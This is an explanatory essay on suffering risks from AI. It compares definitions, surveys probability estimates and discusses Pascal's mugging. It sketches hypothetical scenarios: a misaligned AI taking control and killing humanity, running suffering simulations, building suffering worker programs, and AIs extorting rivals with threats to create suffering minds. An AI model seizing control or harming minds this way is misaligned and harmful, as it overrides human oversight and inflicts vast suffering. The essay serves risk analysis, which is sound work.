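# How likely is astronomical suffering caused by AI, and may a tiny risk of it be ignored?

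## What an s-risk is and what a probability of one refers to

An s-risk, short for "suffering risk", is a risk of suffering on a cosmic scale, vastly exceeding everything that humans and animals have suffered on Earth so far. The idea grew out of the study of existential risks, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as risks of outcomes that would wipe out intelligent life that originated on Earth or permanently and drastically cut short its potential. Research on existential risk has mostly dealt with human extinction, whereas people who study s-risks worry about a future in which humanity or its machines survive, settle space and populate some part of it with beings whose lives are dreadful. According to *‘S-risks’*, a 2022 profile by the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, fewer than fifty people worldwide were working explicitly on the problem.

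An AI system far more capable than people could gain control of enough resources to cause astronomical suffering. AI systems might also be the victims, if software can have experiences. Philosophers of mind disagree about whether it can, and most estimates of the probability of an AI-related s-risk depend on an answer to that question.

### Three definitions

Writers use the term "s-risk" in at least three senses. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), David Althaus and Lukas Gloor apply it to events that would cause a cosmically significant amount of suffering, and they judge significance by comparison with how much suffering the future can be expected to contain anyway. That expected amount is an average over the ways the future might go, and they count only suffering that present actions could affect. The more suffering a forecaster already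 expects, the more an event must cause to count as an s-risk.

In *S-risks*, a 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk, Max Daniel defined s-risks as risks of severe suffering across the cosmos, in amounts far beyond everything that Earth has seen up to now. Other definitions use slightly different thresholds. Baumann's *A typology of s-risks* (2018) requires suffering to exceed the present amount by several orders of magnitude (factors of ten), so factory farming, with its tens of billions of animals a year, does not qualify. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) uses all suffering in human history as its threshold, which is lower than Daniel's if it leaves animals out.

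In the third sense, which 80,000 Hours describes as common in conversation, an s-risk is an outcome worse than human extinction. This measures something different from Daniel's definition, which concerns only the amount of suffering. To judge whether a future is worse than extinction, one has to weigh its suffering against whatever is good in it.

An example from Althaus and Gloor shows the difference. Imagine a future with 10³⁵ happy beings, to which some event adds 10²⁵ miserable ones. If each miserable being suffers on something like a human scale, their suffering far exceeds all the suffering in Earth's history, so the event is an s-risk in Daniel's sense. Althaus and Gloor also classify it as an s-risk by their relative test, unless one already expected far more suffering than this. Yet there are ten billion happy beings for every miserable one, which is proportionally less than one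 miserable person in today's world population. Hardly anyone who gives weight to happiness would say that it would have been better for humanity to die out. That would mean ten billion happy lives cannot make up for one miserable life. Althaus and Gloor call the rate at which happiness makes up for suffering a person's "normative exchange rate", and on some moral views it is that high or does not exist.

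Changing the definition can therefore change the probability by a large factor, even if beliefs about the world stay the same. Suppose a forecaster divides the future into five possibilities with the following probabilities, which are invented for illustration.

| Possible future | Probability | Suffering vastly exceeds Earth's so far? | Worse than extinction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out and nothing that can suffer replaces it | 10% | No | No |
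| A dictatorship confined to Earth keeps people in misery for centuries, then humanity dies out | 1% | No | Yes |
| 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ miserable ones | 20% | Yes | No |
| Misery outweighs happiness across many galaxies | 0.5% | Yes | Yes |
| Everything else | 68.5% | No | No |

This forecaster should put the probability of an s-risk at 20.5% under Daniel's definition and 1.5% under the worse-than-extinction usage. The dictatorship row shows that neither category contains the other, since a future can be worse than extinction without being cosmic in scale. 80,000 Hours also judges the two differently, though without giving numbers. It considers future suffering very likely, potentially in amounts vastly beyond anything so far, but guesses that worse-than-extinction outcomes are very unlikely, much less likely than extinction.

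Some introductions do not clearly separate s-risks from futures worse than extinction. LessWrong's *Risks of Astronomical Suffering (S-risks)*, a reference entry on a forum where much of the AI-risk debate has taken place, suggests that arguably all s-risks are "hyperexistential", meaning fates worse than death on an astronomical scale. That description fits a universe filled with agony but not the 10³⁵ example. Daniel at first presents s-risks as a subclass of existential risks, but then makes an exception for a universe one quarter full of suffering and three quarters full of happiness, which on some moral views might count as humanity reaching its full potential. It is safest to keep "s-risk" for Daniel's sense and to call a future worse than human extinction a worse-than-extinction outcome.

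The same LessWrong entry gives examples of how s-risks relate to extinction. A misaligned AI, meaning one whose goals differ from those its makers intended, might kill everyone and then simulate many suffering alien civilisations, which would be both extinction and an s-risk. It might also keep humans as pets, stunting their future without great suffering, which would be neither extinction nor an s-risk. Because the two can happen together, a forecaster who raises the probability of one need not lower the probability of the other.

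### How an s-risk could come about

Baumann sorts s-risks into three kinds by what causes the suffering, and warns that his examples may cover only a small fraction of the possibilities.

In an incidental s-risk, suffering is a side effect of an efficient way for an agent to achieve some other goal. Factory farming is a smaller-scale example. Farmers do not set out to hurt chickens, but producing meat cheaply makes the chickens suffer. A future equivalent might be an economy that runs on vast numbers of sentient worker programs, or scientific simulations detailed enough to contain beings that feel pain.

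Intentional s-risks (Baumann calls them "agential") involve an agent that deliberately causes harm. The motive could be sadism, hatred of an out-group or revenge, all of which have long histories. Baumann also includes threats, because one side in an escalating conflict may try to make the other yield by threatening the worst outcome it can bring about, even if nobody wants that outcome for its own sake.

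Natural s-risks can occur without any powerful agent. One example would be animals suffering from hunger, disease and predation on a great many planets, as they do on Earth. Baumann considers natural s-risks less worrying than the other kinds because astronomers have found no sign of life elsewhere. He classifies s-risks by cause, so if humans spread wildlife to other planets, the resulting suffering would be an incidental s-risk, not a natural one.

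DiGiovanni's *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks* describes several ways AI failures can produce incidental and intentional s-risks. On the incidental side, a misaligned AI pursuing a goal indifferent to suffering might run sentient simulations to help it plan, or build sentient workers, without trying to spare them pain. On the intentional side, training might accidentally favour spiteful or vengeful tendencies, and AIs with conflicting goals might carry out threats against each other. Another route is a near miss, in which an AI's goals come close to human values but differ in a way that produces great suffering. The reasoning is that an AI trained to care about suffering already treats it as important, so an error in what it cares about could do more harm than indifference. AI failures do not cause natural s-risks, by definition, but they could at most remove the people who might one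 day have relieved such suffering.

An s-risk can involve AI without any AI going wrong. Daniel describes a first generation of sentient programs that are "voiceless", meaning unable to communicate in language, and whose owners make them suffer without noticing. Because the software works as intended and the failure is human, this scenario counts toward the probability of s-risks involving AI but not toward the probability of s-risks from misaligned AI.

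### Probabilities and expected value

In this literature, "risk" usually means an unwanted event that may or may not occur, which is the first meaning the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists for the word. Calling something an s-risk therefore doesn't indicate how likely it is. The likelihood has to be estimated separately, and there is no record of past cosmic catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

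People instead give a subjective probability, a number between 0 and 1 that expresses how strongly they believe, on the evidence they have, that something will happen. Reasonable people can give different numbers for the same event. Repeated outcomes soon show whose weather forecasts are better, but Baumann points out that there is no such feedback for s-risks.

A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another is true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a misaligned AI takes control of the world, and a 1% chance of an s-risk if that happens. The probability that both occur is 0.10 × 0.01 = 0.001, or one in a thousand. Both the 1% and the one in a thousand correctly describe this person's beliefs, but a reader who mistook the first for the second would overestimate the probability of both events by a factor of ten. The one in a thousand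 also excludes s-risks that arise without a misaligned AI taking control, so it is not the person's total probability of an s-risk.

The expected value of a choice is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* illustrates this with a coin toss that costs a dollar to enter and pays three dollars on heads. The player ends up two dollars ahead or one dollar behind, so the expected value is (2 × ½) + (−1 × ½) = ½, or fifty cents, and on the standard theory of rational choice one should play. By the same rule, a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths is exactly as bad as one certain death. Many people accept that, but problems arise as the probability keeps shrinking and the stakes keep growing.

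The stakes of an s-risk depend on one's values. Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize reducing suffering, especially intense suffering, over creating happiness. Much of the early work on s-risks came from people who hold such views. Classical utilitarians, who weigh equal amounts of happiness and suffering equally, can regard the same event as bad but outweighed by happiness elsewhere.

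### Pascal's wager and Pascal's mugging

Two arguments named after the mathematician Blaise Pascal come up often in this debate. Pascal's wager is an argument for believing in God, or at least for taking steps towards belief. If God exists, the believer gains an infinite reward, and if not, the believer loses only something finite. Any positive probability multiplied by infinity is infinity, so belief has a higher expected value than disbelief, however doubtful God's existence may be. Critics have often replied that there are many possible gods, some of whom might reward the opposite behaviour, so disbelief could also have infinite expected value.

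Pascal's mugging replaces the infinite stake with a finite one. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, devised it in the 2007 post *Pascal's Mugging*. A stranger demands five dollars and threatens otherwise to use magic powers from outside our universe to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are a notation for enormous numbers. The number 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes, and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still. The threat is almost certainly empty. But the number takes only a few symbols to write down, and on some formal accounts of probability, a hypothesis is less probable the longer its shortest description is. The number of victims can therefore grow much faster than the probability shrinks, so a strict calculation favours paying. Yudkowsky would not pay. He presented the case as an unsolved problem and worried in particular about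 an AI that followed such calculations exactly.

*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) gives a gentler version with easy arithmetic. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal values the wallet at one happy day and puts the probability that the mugger both has magical powers and will keep his word at one in ten quadrillion. The mugger then offers him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Multiplying the offer by its probability gives an expected 100 happy days, or a net gain of 99 after subtracting the value of the wallet. Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and hands over the wallet.

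Most people think he has made a mistake, and a large literature discusses what the mistake is. For s-risks, though, we first need to settle whether the comparison fits. *Pascal's mugging*, an encyclopedia-style entry on the EA Forum, the main discussion site of the effective altruism movement, cautions that the label belongs only to cases that combine vast stakes with very small probabilities, and that people sometimes misapply it to high-stakes cases whatever their probability. Daniel rejects the comparison with Pascal's wager on similar grounds. He thinks concern about s-risks rests on scientific knowledge about where technology could lead, and that this knowledge might support a probability well above negligible.

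Whether or not he is right about the probability, his reply shows that the debate contains two separate questions. One is how probable an s-risk from AI is, which depends on facts about machines, minds and the incentives of whoever controls the future. The amount of suffering a future would contain is no evidence that it will come about. The other question is how a very small probability of an enormous harm should affect a decision. Someone who puts the chance at one in twenty can act on it without settling what Pascal should have done in the alley, but for someone who puts it at one in a trillion, the decision depends almost entirely on that.

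## The published estimates and what each one measures

Few people have published an estimate of how likely astronomical suffering is. Most of them compared its likelihood with that of human extinction and gave no number, and most of those who gave numbers were estimating the likelihood of some other event.

One of the highest estimates, about 70%, comes from Brian Tomasik's essay *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (2011, last updated in 2019). It is his probability that space colonisation by humans or their post-human descendants, if it happens, will cause more suffering than it prevents. He left out happiness, so a future with a billion happy beings for every miserable one could still count. A slight increase in total suffering would also count, although he expects a large one because a civilisation that captures the energy of stars could run far more minds than planets can support.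 He reached the figure by considering ways colonisation might reduce suffering, such as missions to relieve wild animals on other planets, and judging that most have a counterpart that would add at least as much.

Tomasik also asked other people how likely human-inspired colonisation was to "cause net suffering", and the answers depended heavily on how the question was understood. One respondent, a classical utilitarian, took it to mean that suffering would outweigh happiness and answered 1%, but gave 99% to the claim that there would be more suffering than before colonisation. The respondent has since disowned both figures. Tomasik had meant to ask only about suffering, and he later reworded the question. He put the chance that suffering would outweigh happiness, as a typical classical utilitarian would count them, at slightly below 50%.

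Sotala and Gloor (2017), in *Superintelligence as a Cause or Cure for Risks of Astronomical Suffering*, argue that s-risks and extinction are of "comparable severity and probability". Max Daniel, in his 2017 talk, called s-risks "not much more unlikely" than extinction. In a 2018 Future of Life Institute interview, *Astronomical Future Suffering and Superintelligence with Kaj Sotala*, Sotala said some of his colleagues thought that extreme suffering might be more probable than extinction, though he added that this depends on a lot of assumptions. The "much lower" guess from 80,000 Hours, by contrast, covers only worse-than-extinction outcomes.

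The claim in forum discussions that s-risks are a tenth as likely as extinction has little support. A forum writer who worries about s-risks reported hearing it as a reason not to work on them, but gave no calculation for it. The writer's own "wild guess" was that s-risks are a tenth as likely as several rival AI systems becoming very powerful at about the same time. Someone who puts extinction at 5% and that scenario at 50% would put s-risks at 0.5% using the first ratio and 5% using the second.

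| Who and when | Event | Conditional on | Figure | How they reached it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tomasik, 2011–2019 | Colonisation causes more suffering than it prevents | Humans or post-humans colonise space | About 70% | Judgement after comparing mechanisms |
| Respondent to Tomasik's question | More suffering than before colonisation | Human-inspired colonisation | 99%, since disowned | Personal judgement |
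| Tomasik, forum comment | More suffering than happiness | Human-inspired colonisation | Slightly below 50% | Personal judgement |
| Respondent to Tomasik's question | More suffering than happiness | Human-inspired colonisation | 1%, since disowned | Personal judgement |
| Sotala and Gloor, 2017 | Severe suffering vastly exceeding all suffering on Earth so far | Nothing stated | "Comparable" to extinction | Argument from scenarios |
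| Daniel, 2017 | The same | Nothing stated | "Not much more unlikely" than extinction | Argument about where technology could lead |
| 80,000 Hours, 2022 | An outcome worse than human extinction | Nothing stated | "Much lower" than extinction | Guess |
| Forum claim, reported second-hand | An s-risk, not defined further | Nothing stated | A tenth of extinction | Unknown |
| Various forum writers | A reversed-sign failure, in which an error makes an AI minimise what it was meant to maximise | Varies | Some below one in a million | Informal judgement |

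### Which disagreements are real

Much of the spread in the table disappears when the estimates refer to the same event. For example, Sotala and Gloor, like Daniel, think s-risks in Daniel's sense are about as likely as extinction, or not much less likely, and 80,000 Hours also allows for suffering on that scale. These positions may hardly differ on s-risks in this sense, although they look opposed in the table.

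The 70% and the 99% also measure slightly different things. The respondent compared suffering after colonisation with suffering before it, whereas Tomasik compared a future with colonisation to one without it. These comparisons can give different results if settlers would relieve suffering that already exists elsewhere, or if another civilisation would otherwise have settled the same region of space.

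Tomasik and the respondent disagree about whether suffering would outweigh happiness. Both estimate the probability of the same event under the same condition, but Tomasik puts it at just under 50% and the respondent at 1%. Tomasik's estimate is close to 50% because he finds it unclear whether a random collection of minds would contain more happiness or more suffering.

This gap is large enough to reverse the comparison with extinction. Suppose, for illustration, that human-inspired colonisation has a 50% chance and extinction a 5% chance. On Tomasik's figure, the probability of a colonised future in which suffering outweighs happiness is nearly 25%, about five times that of extinction. On the respondent's figure, it is 0.5%, a tenth of that of extinction. A classical utilitarian would regard such a future as worse than extinction, so 80,000 Hours' guess can be compared with these results.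 80,000 Hours also thinks that humanity will probably settle space if it survives. If it weighs happiness and suffering roughly as a classical utilitarian does, its guess implies a figure much closer to the respondent's 1% than to Tomasik's figure of nearly 50%.

It is harder to say where Sotala and Gloor stand, because they count three kinds of outcome as s-risks:

- In an *astronomical suffering outcome*, some fraction of the population suffers enough to exceed all the suffering in Earth's history. Sotala's example in the interview is one galaxy's worth of people in terrible pain alongside 500 galaxies' worth of happy people.
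- In a *net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones at some point in time.
- In a *pan-generational net suffering outcome*, unhappy lives outnumber happy ones among all the people who will ever live.

Sotala and Gloor score a happy life as +1, an unhappy life as −1 and a life that never happens as 0. By that count, a pan-generational net suffering outcome is always worse than nobody existing, but a net suffering outcome may not be, because conditions might improve later. They accept that classical utilitarians might tolerate either of the other two kinds for the sake of more happiness overall. They give no separate probabilities for the three kinds. A reader could therefore agree that s-risks as a whole are about as probable as extinction, and that the worst are at least as severe, but still think the worst are far less probable.

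People also disagree about what a misaligned AI would do with the universe. Tomasik's percentages concern colonisation by humans and their descendants, so they don't cover a future in which such an AI has replaced humanity. Sotala and Gloor note that earlier writers mostly expected that future to be neither good nor bad. Tomasik thinks that even an AI devoted to making paperclips would want to do science, experiment on sentient creatures and build possibly sentient robots. But he allows that some misaligned AIs might cause less suffering than a human-friendly one.

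### Extinction as a yardstick

An estimate that compares s-risks with extinction is only as definite as the extinction figure it relies on. The best-known survey on extinction risk from AI collected answers from 2,778 AI researchers in 2023 and is described in the *FAQ* of AI Impacts, a research group. The group repeated the survey in 2024 but had not released the results when it wrote the FAQ.

Several figures date from 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives forecasts that a panel of AI experts made in May and June. The current version of *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) includes a March figure from Metaculus, a site that combines its users' forecasts. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) covers the audience of an event at Harvard University. In February, 59 attendees of a summit for leaders in existential-risk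 and AI-safety work gave their probabilities.

| Who and when | Event | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | AI causes human extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| Summit attendees, February 2026 | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100, from any cause | Median 25%, mean 34% |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Human extinction or near-extinction by 2100 | Mean 5%, of which AI accounts for about 3 percentage points |
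| AI experts, May–June 2026 | AI catastrophe by 2100 that kills over 10% of people within five years | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
| Harvard audience, before the event | AI causes extinction or severe disempowerment | Median in the 40–60% range, mean 50.5% |

Only the Metaculus question comes close to measuring extinction alone. Someone could expect AI to kill a tenth of humanity, or to permanently disempower people, and still think extinction is unlikely. One summit attendee put extinction below 10% but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The disempowerment figures may also include some s-risks, since disempowered people could be comfortable or miserable. A ratio of s-risks to "extinction or disempowerment" would then count some s-risks on both sides.

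The figures from well-known individuals are no easier to compare. In September 2026, Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads an AI alignment team at Anthropic, puts the chance of human extinction within the next decade at over 10%. The same article gives Geoffrey Hinton's range of 10% to 20% for extinction from AI, and a 25% figure from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Amodei's figure is for things going "really, really badly", which could include an s-risk, extinction or something milder.

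The event that an estimate refers to can also change when one author cites another. *The Economics of p(doom)* cites the philosopher Toby Ord as giving a probability of about one in six that humanity goes extinct by 2100. Michael Aird's (2020) database of such estimates lists the same figure for existential catastrophe by 2120, which is a broader event over a longer period.

Some estimates of extinction and existential risk still differ widely, though, even when they measure nearly the same thing. Aird lists Ord's estimate of about 10% for an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI over the next century, along with James Fodor's direct response to Ord, which puts it at 0.05%. Fodor considered only one route to catastrophe, which may explain part of the 200-fold difference, but he presented his number mainly to show how much he disagreed. If s-risks were a tenth as likely as extinction,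 their probability would be 0.3% using the Metaculus figure for AI and over 1% using Hubinger's.

### The question about "extremely bad" outcomes

AI Impacts' survey also contains a question that might look like a way to estimate s-risks. Researchers assume that machines will one day outperform humans at every task, then divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. Manifold's *The probability of "extremely bad outcomes e.g., human extinction" from AGI*, a page on a betting site, reproduces the options: "extremely good" (e.g., rapid growth in human flourishing), "on balance good", "more or less neutral", "on balance bad" and "extremely bad" (e.g., human extinction).

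In a 2023 survey, the median researcher gave a 5% probability to an "extremely bad" outcome. According to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), 38% of respondents gave it at least 10%. Neither figure estimates s-risk, because the category includes both extinction and every fate worse than extinction. A researcher who answered 10% might have meant a 10% chance of extinction and no chance of anything worse, or 9% and 1%, or 5% each.

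The box also leaves out some s-risks. A respondent who pictured 10³⁵ happy beings and 10²⁵ miserable ones might well have called that outcome extremely good. Because the question is about effects on humanity, a respondent could also reasonably have ignored suffering among animals or software. The answer therefore gives at most an upper limit on the probability the respondent assigns to an outcome worse than extinction for humans, assuming that machines come to outperform people. It sets no limit on the probability of s-risks whose victims are not human.

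No published survey or forecasting question appears to cover the probability of an s-risk, or of an outcome worse than extinction, separately from that of extinction. Aird's database has dozens of entries on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and asteroids but none for s-risks. The nearest attempt to divide existential catastrophe into types is the *Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, in which researchers estimated the probabilities of five scenarios, assuming that an existential catastrophe occurs. But the scenarios are different ways a catastrophe could happen, and the answers don't show how much suffering would follow.

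Such a question would be easy to add. A survey could split "extremely bad" into "about as bad as extinction" and "much worse than extinction", and include a separate question on the total amount of suffering, including that of animals and digital minds. AI Impacts already gives different versions of its questions to randomly chosen groups of respondents, so it could also test whether the wording affects the answers.

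### How the estimators arrived at their numbers

The statements that put s-risks near extinction are not independent. Sotala, Gloor and Daniel all worked for the Foundational Research Institute, which later became the Center on Long-Term Risk. The Center, whose mission is to reduce suffering, also publishes Tomasik's essay. These ties are no reason to dismiss their work, since people seldom study a risk closely unless they think it matters, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among unconnected researchers would be. Aird gives a similar warning about existential risk estimates in general, because many of the estimators had seen each other's numbers.

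Extinction surveys show how much the choice of respondents can affect an estimate. The Harvard audience had come to hear about existential risk from AI, and its median was about ten times that of the AI researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference partly to self-selection, and partly to a change in the question's wording and the two years of AI progress between the surveys.

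AI Impacts has checked whether its survey result came from researchers who were already worried about AI. It wrote to about 20,000 researchers, did not mention risk in the invitation and heard back from 15%. Among respondents who had thought little or not at all about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines, the median probability of extinction or disempowerment was 5%, the same as for the whole group. This is good evidence that the result did not come from worried researchers. The check does not address an objection that Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, makes in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*. Dietterich read the questions and declined to take part, arguing that asking about extinction in this way promotes the idea that AI threatens human existence. People who have never thought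 about the subject may be the easiest to influence with a leading question. Estimates of s-risk have had no comparable check for either worried respondents or leading questions.

Even careful estimators may not hold their numbers very firmly. Paul Christiano, an AI-safety researcher, estimated that failure to align AI reduces the expected value of the future by about 10%, but Aird quotes him as saying, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." Christiano added that he would give different numbers if asked again. AI Impacts also advises readers to treat its respondents' forecasts as rough estimates. It argues that they are still worth collecting because policy depends on guesses about the future anyway, and because many people had wrongly assumed that AI researchers were not worried.

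Critics of the AI Impacts survey suspect that people unused to thinking in probabilities write "5%" for something they would put at 0.01% or less if they thought it through. For s-risks, an error that large could determine whether Pascal's mugging is a fair comparison.

Forecasters could in principle improve such judgements with practice, but only on questions whose outcomes they eventually learn. The Forecasting Research Institute's experts also put the chance of a mass-casualty AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.08% if progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. By 2031 they will at least know whether it happened, and comparing many such forecasts with the outcomes can show whose judgement is better. Forecasters get no such feedback on estimates of s-risk and have no base rate to start from.

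Many people who know the subject well prefer not to give a number. 80,000 Hours writes that so few people have researched s-risks that "it's hard to know" how likely they are. When a forum user asked whether AI-safety researchers had an informed sense of how s-risks compare with extinction, the person who replied described a common attitude that s-risks are very unlikely, but saw no consensus in the field and gave no figure. The published estimates probably over-represent people who take s-risks seriously, because someone who considers them negligible has little reason to write a paper about them.

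## The view that astronomical suffering is not much less likely than extinction

Daniel's 2017 talk for the Center on Long-Term Risk makes the shortest case that s-risks are not much less likely than extinction caused by AI. People who worry about such an extinction already accept that someone may build a superintelligent AI (one far more capable than any human), that its goals may have nothing to do with human welfare, and that it could command resources on a cosmic scale. If software can also suffer, an AI indifferent to suffering might cause a vast amount of it while pursuing something else. Daniel argues that this would require no technology that the AI-risk community doesn't already discuss, and that the burden of proof is on anyone who worries about extinction from AI but not about s-risks.

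Some of his allies defend the weaker claim that the probability of s-risks is not negligible. Baumann (2017) argues for this in an introduction to s-risks, and the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Non-Negligible* reaches the same conclusion. A probability of one in a thousand might count as non-negligible, but it would be fifty times lower than a 5% probability of extinction. DiGiovanni, who also wants more work on s-risks, accepts that the worst of them seem much less likely than extinction.

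Daniel also grants that people are very unlikely to create large numbers of suffering AIs on purpose, or to build an AI whose ultimate goal is to create suffering. His case therefore depends on astronomical suffering arising in ways that involve no cruelty.

### Four routes that need no cruelty

**Simulations run for information.** An AI devoted to making paperclips could simulate the evolution of life many times over to learn how likely it is to meet aliens who might interfere. Sotala and Gloor point out that such simulations might repeat the suffering of wild animals throughout Earth's history. An AI might also simulate people to study their psychology, then delete them. Bostrom calls harm to minds inside a computation "mindcrime".

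For this to become an s-risk, simulated creatures must be able to feel, and the simulations must be detailed enough to contain such creatures. The detail must also be worth the extra computation, which DiGiovanni finds plausible because finer simulations could give better forecasts. The AI must then leave the suffering in, either to keep the results accurate or to save effort, and must run astronomical numbers of these simulations. The need for so much detail seems the most doubtful of these conditions. Engineers predict how a gas will behave without tracking every molecule, and an AI able to settle galaxies might find similar shortcuts.

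**Suffering subprograms.** An AI with large projects might build robots or programs to carry them out, and these workers might suffer. Pain teaches people not to touch a hot plate, and Sotala and Gloor suggest that it may have evolved because it is the simplest way to guide behaviour. They add that the workers might have little pleasure to make up for the pain. They cite a psychological hypothesis that fear and anger prompt specific responses, while joy encourages the kind of play that builds an individual's skills and friendships. An AI that only needed its workers to do their jobs might have little reason to give them joy.

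This route requires that fairly simple software can suffer, that suffering can guide it using no more resources than any alternative would, and that the AI has no reason to spend extra resources on a kinder design. Theories of consciousness offer little help with the first condition. An interviewee in Asterisk's *Are AIs People?* doubts that a program with five registers sharing information through a central one would be conscious, but the theories don't specify how much more complexity would be needed. Sotala and Gloor note that the simpler the algorithms that can suffer, the more of them an indifferent AI is likely to create.

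No one knows whether suffering would be useful, either. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed minds motivated by "gradients of bliss", which would respond to greater and lesser pleasure without feeling pain. DiGiovanni thinks an s-risk of this kind is unlikely by default if such minds are easy to build and work as well as minds that suffer. Bostrom warns that anxious or unhappy minds might be more productive. The economist Robin Hanson expects digital copies of human brains to work most of the time and be generally happy, but Sotala and Gloor reply that this depends on economic pressure happening to favor well-being.

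An AI could take this route even if it cared about suffering. Sotala and Gloor imagine one that follows classical utilitarianism and accepts Bostrom's estimate that each second of delay in colonising space loses 10¹⁴ potential lives. It might decide that designing painless robots would take too long and send out ones that suffer.

**Voiceless digital minds.** The first sentient programs might be unable to tell anyone that they were suffering. Baumann observes that many philosophers and scientists failed to recognise sentience in animals for thousands of years, and that no reliable test for it exists in systems very different from human brains. For this to lead to astronomical suffering, people must create software that can suffer before they can recognise its suffering, and they must run it in large numbers. Its experiences must also be bad, and the mistake must last long enough. If people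 discovered the mistake after a few decades and cared enough to correct it, they might have done a terrible wrong without causing suffering on an astronomical scale.

Such a mistake may happen soon. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (Long, Sebo and colleagues, 2024) argues that there is a realistic possibility that some AI systems will be conscious, or capable of robust agency, in the near future. In April 2026 the Center for AI Safety and academic collaborators reported states in AI models that work like pleasure and pain and affect the models' behaviour, according to The Posthumanist's *When Will Enough Be Enough?*. This finding doesn't establish whether the models feel anything. What chatbots say is poor evidence either way, because a model trained on human writing can describe pain whether or not it feels any.

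Daniel uses an episode of the television series *Black Mirror* to illustrate how conflict and threats could lead to astronomical suffering. A man called Matt has to persuade digital copies of people to run their owners' homes. When a copy called Greta refuses, he speeds up time for her, so that she endures months of solitary confinement while he waits a few seconds. Matt wants her to obey and does not value her suffering for its own sake. Sotala and Gloor describe a similar tactic on a larger scale, in which a superintelligent AI creates large numbers of suffering minds to extort concessions from a rival that cares about suffering.

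For conflict to cause astronomical suffering, there must be at least two agents with conflicting goals, each strong enough to resist the other. One of them must care about what the other threatens, and someone must carry out a threat because bargaining has failed. DiGiovanni accepts that AIs would have an incentive to avoid this outcome, since it leaves every side worse off. But many wars also leave every side worse off, and he expects the known causes of war between rational opponents to apply to AIs too. Sotala and Gloor warn that if engineers gave an AI the backup goal of reducing suffering, rival AIs could gain power over it by creating more suffering.

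### Why Daniel says this is not Pascal's wager

Daniel wanted his audience to remember one thing about the probability of s-risks: "This is not Pascal's wager!" Pascal's hell, he says, comes from one arbitrarily chosen collection of ancient books and is no more probable than rival hells. S-risks depend mainly on superintelligent AI and artificial sentience, and people have independent reasons to expect both. He adds that most contemporary views in the philosophy of mind allow for artificial sentience in principle, and that researchers have outlined a roadmap for emulating brains.

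Baumann's (2017) FAQ on s-risks supports the same point with a thought experiment in which someone replaces the neurons in a brain one at a time with chips that do exactly the same job. Anyone who thinks the finished machine would feel nothing has to say at what stage the feeling stopped. Baumann accepts that the debate is unsettled and claims only that artificial sentience is plausible.

Daniel's reply rebuts one form of the comparison with Pascal's mugging. The mugger can name any number of victims, and the size of the threat is the only reason to take it seriously. By contrast, nobody inferred from the number of possible programs that software might suffer, and the technologies would be worth forecasting even if the stakes were small.

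The reply does not show that astronomical suffering is likely enough to avoid the comparison with Pascal's mugging. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, a post on the EA Forum, points out that people routinely insure against or try to prevent one-in-a-million risks, so risks at least that likely should not raise worries about Pascal's mugging. Whether astronomical suffering is even that likely depends on the probability that all its necessary conditions are met together.

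### From plausible ingredients to a probable outcome

A route can be improbable even if every step along it is plausible. If a route has five steps, each with a 20% chance of happening if the earlier ones have happened, the chance of completing it is 0.2⁵, or about 0.03%. If each step has an 80% chance, the chance of completing it is about 33%. People call both 20% and 80% chances plausible, so Baumann's remark that all the assumptions behind s-risks are plausible is compatible with either result.

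Baumann also mentions a related mistake, the "giant cheesecake fallacy". An advanced AI could build enormous cheesecakes, but that is no reason to expect it to unless it has a motive. Better technology makes almost everything easier to create, including suffering, so anyone who predicts suffering also needs to identify a motive for creating it.

Defenders of Daniel's view can reply that the steps make one another more likely. An AI that spreads through space will probably have work for many programs, and if it does not care about humans, it may not care about those programs either. The probability of each step should therefore be estimated on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened. Extinction also shares some of these steps, because both outcomes can begin with a misaligned AI taking control.

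Invented numbers can illustrate the size of this effect. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a misaligned AI takes control, and an 80% chance that it then kills everyone. The chance of extinction by this path is then 4%. Suppose also that an s-risk requires three further things after the takeover: software can suffer, suffering is useful to the AI, and the AI creates it on a cosmic scale. If each has an 80% chance, the probability of an s-risk is about 2.6%, roughly two thirds that of extinction. If each has a 20% chance, it is 0.04%, a hundredth that of extinction.

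Daniel's conclusion therefore requires both a shared starting point and extra steps that are probable, but his talk mostly gives reasons to think those steps are possible. Sotala and Gloor likewise call the requirements for consciousness and suffering "a major question mark".

### Many paths

Baumann and the Center for Reducing Suffering reply that no single route to astronomical suffering has to be likely. They call s-risks "disjunctive", meaning that any one of several routes would be enough. If ten independent routes each have a 0.1% chance, the probability that at least one happens is 1 − 0.999¹⁰, or about 1.0%.

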